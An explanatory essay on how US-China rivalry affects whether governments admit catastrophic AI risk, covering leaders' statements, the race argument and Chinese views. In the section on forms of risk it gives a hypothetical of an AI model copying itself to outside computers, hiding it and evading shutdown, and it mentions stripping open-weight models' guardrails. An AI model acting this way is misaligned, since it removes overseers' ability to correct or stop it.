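# Rivalry between the United States and China and the willingness of governments to acknowledge catastrophic AI risk

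## What does it mean for a government to acknowledge catastrophic AI risk?

On 13 September 2026, a reporter at US President Donald Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the artificial intelligence (AI) industry should slow down or be regulated. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he said, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC7 San Francisco. On 24 September, Chinese President Xi Jinping, arriving at the White House for a state visit, said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. He also proposed joint work to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

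The contrast between Trump and Xi is real, but smaller than it looks. Trump said "we can put guardrails" but gave no specifics, and Xi did not offer to slow anything down. Both governments kept promoting their AI industries. Trump kept supporting data centers, where companies train and run AI, while politicians of both parties were backing away from them. China's national AI Plus programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services, according to Kyle Chan's written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee. Beijing's objection to American export controls also suggests that it is not looking for ways to slow down. The controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) noted during the visit that Beijing objects to them because they hold its companies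 back.

American officials often argue that their country cannot slow AI development because China would not, and Chinese officials have their own reasons for not falling behind. This rivalry may keep governments quiet about catastrophic risk, since a leader who admits that AI could kill very large numbers of people might give the other country an argument or a lead. Other explanations are possible, such as leaders not believing that the risk is real. Telling these explanations apart requires some agreement on what counts as an admission.

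### The risk and its main forms

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control, whether by accident, misuse or its own action. Much of what politicians discuss about AI falls outside this definition. When Barack Obama urged Democrats in September 2026 to make AI a campaign issue, he talked about a plan for safety in general, children and lost jobs. Voters were complaining about electricity bills and farmland. A government could legislate on all of these issues without addressing catastrophic risk.

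The definition also covers disasters far less severe than human extinction, the outcome some researchers fear most. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cites a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, who estimated a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The analysts ABC News interviewed disagreed about how likely any such catastrophe is.

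Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes. For example, a model running part of a company's research might copy itself onto outside computers, hide the copying, and keep operating after engineers shut down the original. People who worry about this tend to start from how little developers understand the systems they build. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks, told the Associated Press that companies were building a mind "without understanding what it wants".

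In misuse for mass harm, people deliberately use AI to do damage they lack the skill to do alone. A terrorist group without a trained biologist, for example, might use a model's help to grow and spread a pathogen. Such misuse is harder to prevent with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove these models' guardrails.

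AI in military decisions could produce a catastrophe without anyone intending harm or the AI turning against its operators. For example, software that analyzes radar and satellite data could mistake a research rocket for a missile attack and recommend retaliation to officers who have a few minutes to decide. Even software that isn't especially capable could cause a catastrophe this way if people were used to trusting it.

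Governments acknowledge misuse the most readily of the three. Xi named it in Washington. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Governments are probably readier to acknowledge misuse because they can blame it on somebody else, such as a terrorist or a hostile spy service, and because security agencies already know how to supply the remedies. Blame for a loss of control would fall on the developer and on the government that had encouraged the developer. Xi's phrase about human control comes close to the subject, but a leader can call for AI to stay under control without taking any view on whether it might escape.

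### Four degrees of acknowledgement

A government acknowledges catastrophic AI risk when it treats the risk as real, which it can do to four degrees. This scale is meant for comparing very different political systems, and no government uses it.

1. *Naming the risk.* Xi's remarks in Washington qualify, if only just. He named misuse, and he presented human control as something that governments have to secure.
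2. *Saying that one's own systems could cause it.* Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, came near this in September 2026. He was talking about American industry when he called for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". He leads one chamber of the legislature, however, and does not speak for the administration.
3. *Bearing a cost to reduce it.* In June 2026 the Trump administration was debating how to release two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. That same month a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, matched the ability of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to carry out tasks on their own. Holding American models back at such a moment would cost a company sales and the country some of its lead. A debate is not yet a decision, so this is a possible case and not a clear one.
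4. *Accepting a limit shared with the rival.* A clear case would be an agreement that capped the computing power any developer may use to train one model, with each side able to check on the other. Washington and Beijing have nothing of the kind. The nearest precedent is narrow: in November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI dialogue that the two governments set up at the September 2026 summit gives them somewhere to talk and does not by itself limit anything.

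Governments need not reach these levels of acknowledgment in order. A ministry might hold a model back for months, at real expense, while its leaders never mention catastrophe in public. A costly measure also counts as acknowledgment only if the government takes it because of catastrophic risk. Export controls cost American chipmakers a good deal of business, but if the purpose is to keep a competitor behind, they don't show whether the officials who wrote them think AI is dangerous in American hands.

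Trump's remarks in Ireland fall short of even the first degree of acknowledgment. He conceded that some rules might be needed, then dismissed the warnings as about "things that won't happen". But his administration had spent part of June arguing over whether Anthropic's models were safe to release, so the American position is unclear.

### Whose words count as a state's position

A leader's speech has the most authority and usually the least detail. Trump was speaking off the cuff at a golf tournament, and an American president's remark changes little until an order, a rule or a budget follows it. Xi was giving a formal address at the White House during a state visit. Chinese officials repeat and elaborate on a leader's phrases long after he has used them, so Xi's exact wording deserves more attention than Trump's, although he chose it for a foreign audience.

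Outsiders mostly learn what leaders tell each other in private from readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting, and the two governments' readouts may differ. For example, according to ABC News and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred label. It would be rash to treat this as a joint position without finding the same claim in a Chinese text.

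The Chinese Communist Party directs the state, so its central documents have a force that an American party's platform does not. They set priorities for ministries and provinces, and they go through long drafting before they are issued. A sentence about AI risk in one of these documents is therefore better evidence of a settled view than the same sentence in a speech, though it does not bind any company directly.

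Ministries' rules are the best evidence for the third degree because they oblige somebody to do something, but the motive behind them can be unclear. A Chinese regulation that requires a review of chatbots before release may serve censorship as much as public safety. The wording will not always reveal the motive, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. American rules that invoke "national security" can be nearly as hard to interpret.

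Articles by government advisers are the easiest evidence to read too much into. An adviser may be testing an idea on behalf of superiors, lobbying them, or just giving an opinion. If a party journal in China prints the article, its editors at least thought the view permissible. That is useful to know, but it is far from showing that the view is government policy.

A company's warning is not evidence of a state's position. It may be good evidence about the risk, since the company works directly with the systems, but companies also have products to sell and rivals to hinder. The day before Trump spoke in Ireland, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. The evidence of the American position is how officials responded. Trump blamed "negative forces".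 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said he expected officials responsible for cyber and technology policy to meet that week about next steps. These responses came from the same administration at about the same time, and where they differ, what the officials go on to do should count for more than either.

### Why these two countries, and how far apart they are

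The United States and China are central because they build nearly all the frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capabilities index, finds that the most capable models since 2023 have all come from the United States, with Chinese models some months behind. Washington can also restrict China's supply of advanced chips. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese firms responded to the American curbs by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology. Both countries also have large armed forces that want AI, and Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use it for defence and attack. A limit would cover almost every frontier developer if both governments accepted it, but would leave out a major competitor if either refused.

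Russia matters here mainly as a nuclear power. It is not a leading AI developer, but it and the United States hold most of the world's nuclear warheads. Its choices therefore affect nuclear command, meaning the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders.

Estimates from 2026 of the technical gap between the two countries range from weeks to most of a year. The most recent ranking heavily favours American models. In early December, Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 each for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came twelfth. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world before Artificial Analysis changed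 its tests in late October, so part of its drop is an artefact of the change. The new tests added harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished questions. Qi, who runs an AI business, thinks they are fairer and exposed a weakness that the old tests hid.

Earlier in the year, reports had suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI was narrowing. In April, according to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7%. In July, analysts told Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, that Kimi K3 could narrow the lead to weeks. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Government evaluations were less favourable to the Chinese models. In April, the US Center for AI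 Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK AISI / CAISI (2026) preliminary assessment, a joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models.

Much of this disagreement comes from the unit used to measure the gap. In Epoch AI's table for 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December, scored 144.6, about 5% below the 152.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released ten days later. But OpenAI's small o4-mini model had already scored 144.9 in April, so the same gap can be described as seven and a half months. Months are more useful for judging what would be lost in a pause. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

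In late 2026, Chinese models seem to be several months behind American ones, perhaps as many as nine. The nine-month figure comes from Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Writing in late November, Ahmed blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so a government that knows about its laboratories' unreleased models may see a different gap.

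The lag matters for misuse as well as for the race, because the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download them for free. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 did about as well on a set of hacking tasks as the best closed American models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind. In the institute's 2025 tests, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

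## How does the argument that America cannot slow down because of China work?

American officials who oppose a slowdown often talk about China, partly because a lead of several months is small enough to lose. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, summed up their reasoning fairly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, though he rejects it as "complete BS": "if we slow down, China won't, and they're going to win the race". This is the main American form of the rivalry narrative, a public account of AI as a contest between states, which people use to justify or reject policies.

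### Four premises, and what each is about

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive power over the others.
2. China will not slow its own development, whatever the United States does.
3. If the United States slows down, China will therefore take the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk that comes from American haste.

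If all four hold, the United States should not slow down.

The premise about decisive power is a factual prediction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two philosophers who oppose racing, reconstruct the reasoning behind it in *Against racing to AGI*. People who favour a race expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) fairly soon. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They reason that the first country to control AGI could automate most labour, including research. Its economy and technology would then pull away from everyone else's, and it could use that lead to build enough military power to dominate the world. If AI brings a smaller advantage, losing the race matters much less, because the other countries could catch up or resist the winner together.

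Whether China will keep going regardless is also a factual question, but it is hard to answer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules, because its internal deliberations are opaque. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Even if China does keep going, whether it takes the lead also depends on timing, since a six-week American pause would not by itself erase a seven-month American lead.

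Weighing a Chinese lead against the risk of racing requires both facts and value judgments. Suppose slowing down raises the chance of a Chinese lead by *p*, and racing raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by *q*. If *L* is how bad a Chinese lead would be and *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be, racing makes sense only when *p* × *L* is greater than *q* × *C*. With invented values of 30 percentage points for *p* and 3 for *q*, racing makes sense only if the catastrophe is less than ten times as bad as a Chinese lead.

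*p* and *q* are matters of fact, though nobody can measure them well, while *L* and *C* also depend on values. Someone who regards permanent domination by an authoritarian state as nearly as bad as extinction will accept far more risk than someone who would rather lose a contest than risk everyone's life. It also matters whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves American interests from the claim that racing is morally right, which requires an American victory to be better for the world as a whole. A catastrophe would kill or disempower Americans too, so it matters even to someone who cares only about them.

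Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In this version of their table, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers show only how each country ranks the outcomes.

| | China holds back | China races |
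|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the United States and China face the same payoffs. If one holds back, the other gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If one races, the other gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. With these payoffs, the argument doesn't depend on China refusing to slow down, because the United States would race even if China held back. A politician who says America would gladly slow down if China did is making a weaker argument for racing, which evidence that China would slow down could overturn. Whether governments actually rank the outcomes this way is open to dispute.

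Many people who favour racing admit that AGI could escape human control. Some of them think moving fast reduces safety less than it seems to, because researchers need advanced systems to study and may need those systems' help to make later ones behave as intended. They also expect AI to speed up AI research. If it does, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, which would explain why such a small gap worries them.

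### From China's 2017 plan to the hearings of 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025. "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI," he said. Both of the earlier dates have passed, and American frontier models are still ahead. Fear of falling behind spread anyway, and soon drew criticism. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) described fear of inferiority as a main motive for AI research in China, the United States and Europe, and warned that thinking of AI as a race made technical precautions less likely.

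Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its final report, in March 2021, opened with a warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners wanted far more federal money for AI research. They also wanted the US government to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so they thought the country could compete hard and still agree to a limit with its rivals.

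Until 2023 people used the argument mainly to win money and attention for AI. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and people began to use the argument against that proposal. Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a pause because "it will simply benefit China". In June Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, went further in an essay that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

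In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. By then both parties had taken up the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that Joe Biden, in his farewell address in January 2025, warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats and insisted that America, not China, must lead. His officials were blunter in private. Every risk they took "was calculated to keep China from beating us", according to a journalistic account quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

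At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2025, the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race". Its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI, a witness, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". None of the three disputed that the United States should race, and that shared premise left little room for a proposal to slow down. That July, the Trump administration put winning the race in the title of its AI Action Plan.

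By 2026 the hearings had become more technical, with witnesses spending much of their time on how China acquires American technology, but politicians' language outside the hearings had grown simpler. In June, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that American officials were describing the contest as one between an American "superhero" and a Chinese "supervillain". It named Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks as worried about America's shrinking lead. This language makes the value judgement in the fourth premise look like a plain fact.

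### Three positions on the risk

People who oppose an American slowdown because of China don't all agree on whether AI is dangerous. In late 2026 they held at least three positions: that the risk is exaggerated, that it is real but losing to China would be worse, and that it is real and so the more careful country has to win.

Trump mostly considers the risk exaggerated. In a post on his social network on 21 September, he mocked the idea that "AI is going to kill us" and compared it to environmentalists' warnings about climate change, which he also considers false. He wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and "I'm not going to stifle Growth", as CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) reported. According to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), he resists a slowdown on the grounds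 that it would help China catch up.

He isn't entirely consistent. On the flight home from Ireland he denied that he was playing the risks down, and said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot". According to the Associated Press story on his remarks, as published by AsiaOne, he also suggested that winning would help address the risks, which implies that there are some. In his September post he promised to be careful and said the Justice Department could "rein things in".

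The China argument is useful to Trump whether or not it is sound. It gives him a patriotic answer to complaints about the data centers he supports and a reason to refuse rules that the industry dislikes. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, uses it the same way, saying "We're not the only country that has advanced AI labs". Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in technology companies generally do better when regulation is light.

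Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has most clearly stated the position that losing to China would be worse than AI's other risks. "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," he told the Economic Club of New York in June. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he placed this above concerns about safety or lost jobs. This position ranks the dangers of AI second without denying them. In October, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026), Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. He has also told Congress that AI companies should be legally liable for what they build. House Speaker Mike Johnson holds much the same position. He wants guardrails, but not if they mean losing America's "edge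 in the global competition", which he called a national security threat.

In November Bessent made the danger of AI part of the case for staying ahead. On the 10th he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries should work together against shared risks and keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, he said of Chinese AI that "their models are dangerous". Together with his June speech, these remarks amount to a claim that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

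The claim is partly true, because if American companies build a model that is good at hacking several months before anyone else has an equivalent, defenders can use those months to find and repair weaknesses. But a lead doesn't stop an attacker from downloading a Chinese model or protect systems that stay unrepaired. Bessent also benefits from talking up the lead. He described himself as a point person on AI policy and the point person on economic relations with China, and he said Beijing was willing to talk about AI "because we are ahead". If he admitted that the United States might want to slow down for its own reasons, he would lose what he regards as his main source of leverage.

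The third position, that the more careful country has to win, takes the risk most seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for it in a June 2024 essay. He expected superintelligence to be hard to control and thought a comfortable American lead would leave time to make it safe, while a close race would not. He wrote that in the race to AGI, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". On this view, a Chinese victory would be bad in itself and also make a catastrophe more likely, because China would be less careful. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bets on AI's growth.

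This position depends on the United States being more careful than China. Trump weakens it whenever he cites China to argue against guardrails, because American precautions are supposed to be the reason the United States has to win.

Only people who think the risk is exaggerated are denying it. Someone can hold either of the other two positions and still think the chance of catastrophe is high, and the slogans don't show which position a speaker holds. Andreessen in 2023 and Bessent in 2026 both said, in almost the same words, that the greatest risk was a Chinese lead. Andreessen wrote this in an essay dismissing the fear that AI would kill people, while Bessent was ranking one danger above others.

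### The companies' use of the argument

Company leaders have cited competition with China for years, often when they wanted something from the government. OpenAI told the Trump administration that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him alongside Trump as evidence that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, but they doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

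Slowing rivals would also protect American companies' sales. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate hearing in December that Chinese laboratories used distillation to "freeload" on American investment and stay close behind. His complaint was about both national security and a competitor copying his employer's product. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a summer 2026 interview from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, company officials talked about getting the best technology to the American government and those of its closest allies, which are also customers.

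A critique that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length calls the story of a US-China race for dominance largely a fiction. It says that many of the story's promoters stand to gain investments, looser rules and influence, and that the companies really racing for AGI are mostly American ones competing with each other. Those incentives would be a good reason to check the companies' claims against other evidence, but they wouldn't make the claims false, since a company can profit from a real danger.

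The companies' behaviour in September 2026 is also hard to explain by self-interest alone. When Anthropic's Amodei called for a slowdown, he still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". This is close to Aschenbrenner's position, but Amodei drew a more cautious conclusion from it. Altman, who was also slowing OpenAI's development, wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", ABC News reported. He mentioned only American pressure, which leaves open how much Chinese pressure might justify.

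### Congress and Chinese open-weight models

During 2026, attention in Congress moved from who would build the most capable model to whose models everyone else would use. In September, members advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November, two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, the delivery service DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese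 open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

The chairmen compared the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace, because a developer can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products. They also fear that companies will depend on Chinese suppliers who later change the terms. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

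Moolenaar and Garbarino are therefore extending the argument beyond AGI. Even if leadership in AI never brings world domination, a country could gain considerable power by supplying the models that other countries' companies run on. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), which announced the findings, presents the problem as a choice between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Moolenaar and Garbarino's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative. American developers of open models would benefit directly from that policy. Moolenaar's committee would benefit too, because it exists to deal with competition from China and becomes more important as that competition does.

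The chairmen speak openly about misuse but treat it mainly as a danger of Chinese models. An American open-weight model of the same ability would pose much of the same danger.

### What supports the worry

The best evidence comes from hacking. According to the chairmen, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers without human help. It did this about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American developer competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also found Zhipu's model to be the best at hacking of any open-weight model so far. The chairmen estimate that removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

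Opponents of a slowdown fear cases like this one, in which an American company held back a dangerous capability and a Chinese company was giving away something similar within half a year. Holding back also gave defenders about five months, which is valuable if they use the time to fix their systems.

Some of the incidents that officials cite are better established than others. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days. The chairmen, relying on public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Bessent's favourite example, that Iranians used a Chinese model to turn off the refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores, is less well established. France does blame Iran for the October attacks, in which hackers raised the temperature of supermarket freezers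 and spoiled large amounts of food. But Chinese state media denied that Chinese AI was involved, and nobody had independently confirmed Bessent's claim when International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) reported it.

China's record of taking technology somewhat supports the premise that it would use an American slowdown to catch up. Lohn (2026), testifying to the US-China commission in April, traced the record back more than twenty years to Titan Rain, a series of Chinese attacks on the American government and defence contractors. In 2009, a campaign called Operation Aurora took intellectual property from large American technology companies. More recently, according to the chairmen, federal investigators found that major Chinese AI developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American models. Such copying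 would help China catch up, but it is less clear that it would help China move ahead, because it depends on American models.

There are also reasons to fear what China would do with a lead in AI. China is a one-party state that uses technology to watch its own population, and its military has long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. This gives Americans and people in many other countries a reason not to want China to dominate the world. The hacking cases and the history of theft cannot settle the separate question of how much risk of catastrophe they should accept to prevent that.

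The evidence that AI leadership brings decisive power is much thinner, because it consists mostly of forecasts about systems that don't yet exist. American models also pose dangers now. Trump wrote his September post after American companies' frontier models had carried out a series of hacks. CyberScoop reported that the hacks alarmed policymakers and led to calls for more oversight.

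## Does Beijing reason in the same way?

Like American politicians, Chinese officials refuse to slow AI development and blame a rival. But while the Americans worry about losing first place, Chinese officials point to what foreign powers did to China the last time it fell behind.

### Backwardness as a danger

Chinese schools teach that Britain and other powers defeated the Qing empire in the nineteenth century because its weapons and industry were backward. Xi has repeated a saying that sums up this lesson, 落后就要挨打, "those who fall behind get beaten". On this view, falling behind is a security problem even if no enemy is planning an attack, so a government that holds back a major technology because it is dangerous only replaces that danger with the danger of falling behind.

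Chinese commentators have a stock phrase for this reasoning, 不发展是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity". It seems to be more common among scholars and people in industry than in party documents. Xi said something similar in May 2014, when he told a summit in Shanghai that for most Asian countries "development is the greatest security". He was talking about poverty and regional conflict, so the remark is evidence of a habit of thought rather than a policy on AI.

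The official doctrine, 统筹发展和安全 ("coordinating development and security"), is milder. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, commit the state to giving the two equal weight. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) presents this principle as the basis of Chinese policy at home and of China's proposals abroad. American politicians usually assume that safety rules slow development. Under the Chinese doctrine, they don't have to, which makes the doctrine easy to agree with but not much help to a regulator faced with a profitable model that may be dangerous. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", it is also unclear whether the regulator should be protecting the party's control of information, the supply of chips, or people's ability to switch a system off.

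Chinese experts can therefore accept the doctrine and still disagree about speed. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first in *Superintelligence development* (2026), a China Daily interview by a commentator from the party's main newspaper. The headline ended "Better slow than sorry", though China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own.

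China's pursuit of self-reliance comes from the same history. In April 2018 the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American components and nearly put it out of business. The next month Xi told China's leading scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. American controls on advanced AI chips followed in October 2022, and officials who already believed that dependence was dangerous took them as proof. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money, only the embargo on high-end chips.

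### Safety talk as containment

Chinese writers were suspicious of Western proposals on AI safety well before the arguments of 2026. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023), writing about military AI for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, said that the United States and Europe treated non-binding "soft rules" as a tool for building their own advantage. In October 2023, China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for international cooperation on AI risks and also opposed blocs and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' development. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, went further and described the definition of AI risk as a new field of international competition, in which countries and companies promote whichever account suits them. She thought this competition might be a necessary way of learning about such an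 uncertain technology.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons meet some of the same resistance. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warned that the analogy hides differences between the two technologies and makes it tempting to see AI as a second Cold War between only two countries.

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is the best evidence so far for this suspicion. He called for a slowdown to avoid losing control of AI, and also for continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation, and better protection against theft of model weights. He wrote that these measures, done well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted the sentence and counted twelve mentions of China in the essay.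 Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"), a Global Times commentary, described the plan as first strangling China to open up a gap, then bargaining over a joint slowdown.

The commentary was hostile but roughly right about the order of the steps. Amodei said he wanted to hold China back before asking it to cooperate, because an American slowdown would otherwise let China pass. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, told the Global Times that this was a contradiction, since Amodei admitted that a global slowdown would need China's help. It is a contradiction only if pressure makes Beijing less willing to help, and Amodei was betting that it wouldn't.

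Other critics suggested a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company gains policy importance and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations. Western critics made similar arguments that week. Chinese developers have a commercial interest of their own in cheaper access to American chips.

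None of this denies the risk. The Global Times commentary conceded that rapid progress in AI had brought a danger of technology escaping control, and called this a problem for all humanity, but it rejected the remedy and the people proposing it.

### Chips, distillation and the American reply

American officials have given Beijing some reason to think that the chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead. In September 2022, a few weeks before the controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department justified the controls more narrowly, saying that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

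Both accounts can be true. The same chips run weapons simulations, surveillance systems and shopping assistants, so chip controls strict enough to hinder the Chinese military will also hinder Chinese companies. American officials can sincerely regard the harm to companies as an unavoidable side effect, but Sullivan's remarks give Chinese officials reason to doubt that.

The argument over distillation is similar. The United States had been making its case since at least April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports him saying that distillation lets foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip out guardrails. He meant guardrails that keep answers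 "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which have little to do with catastrophe. A stronger safety argument is that a copy may keep the original's skill at hacking or biology without its training to refuse dangerous requests.

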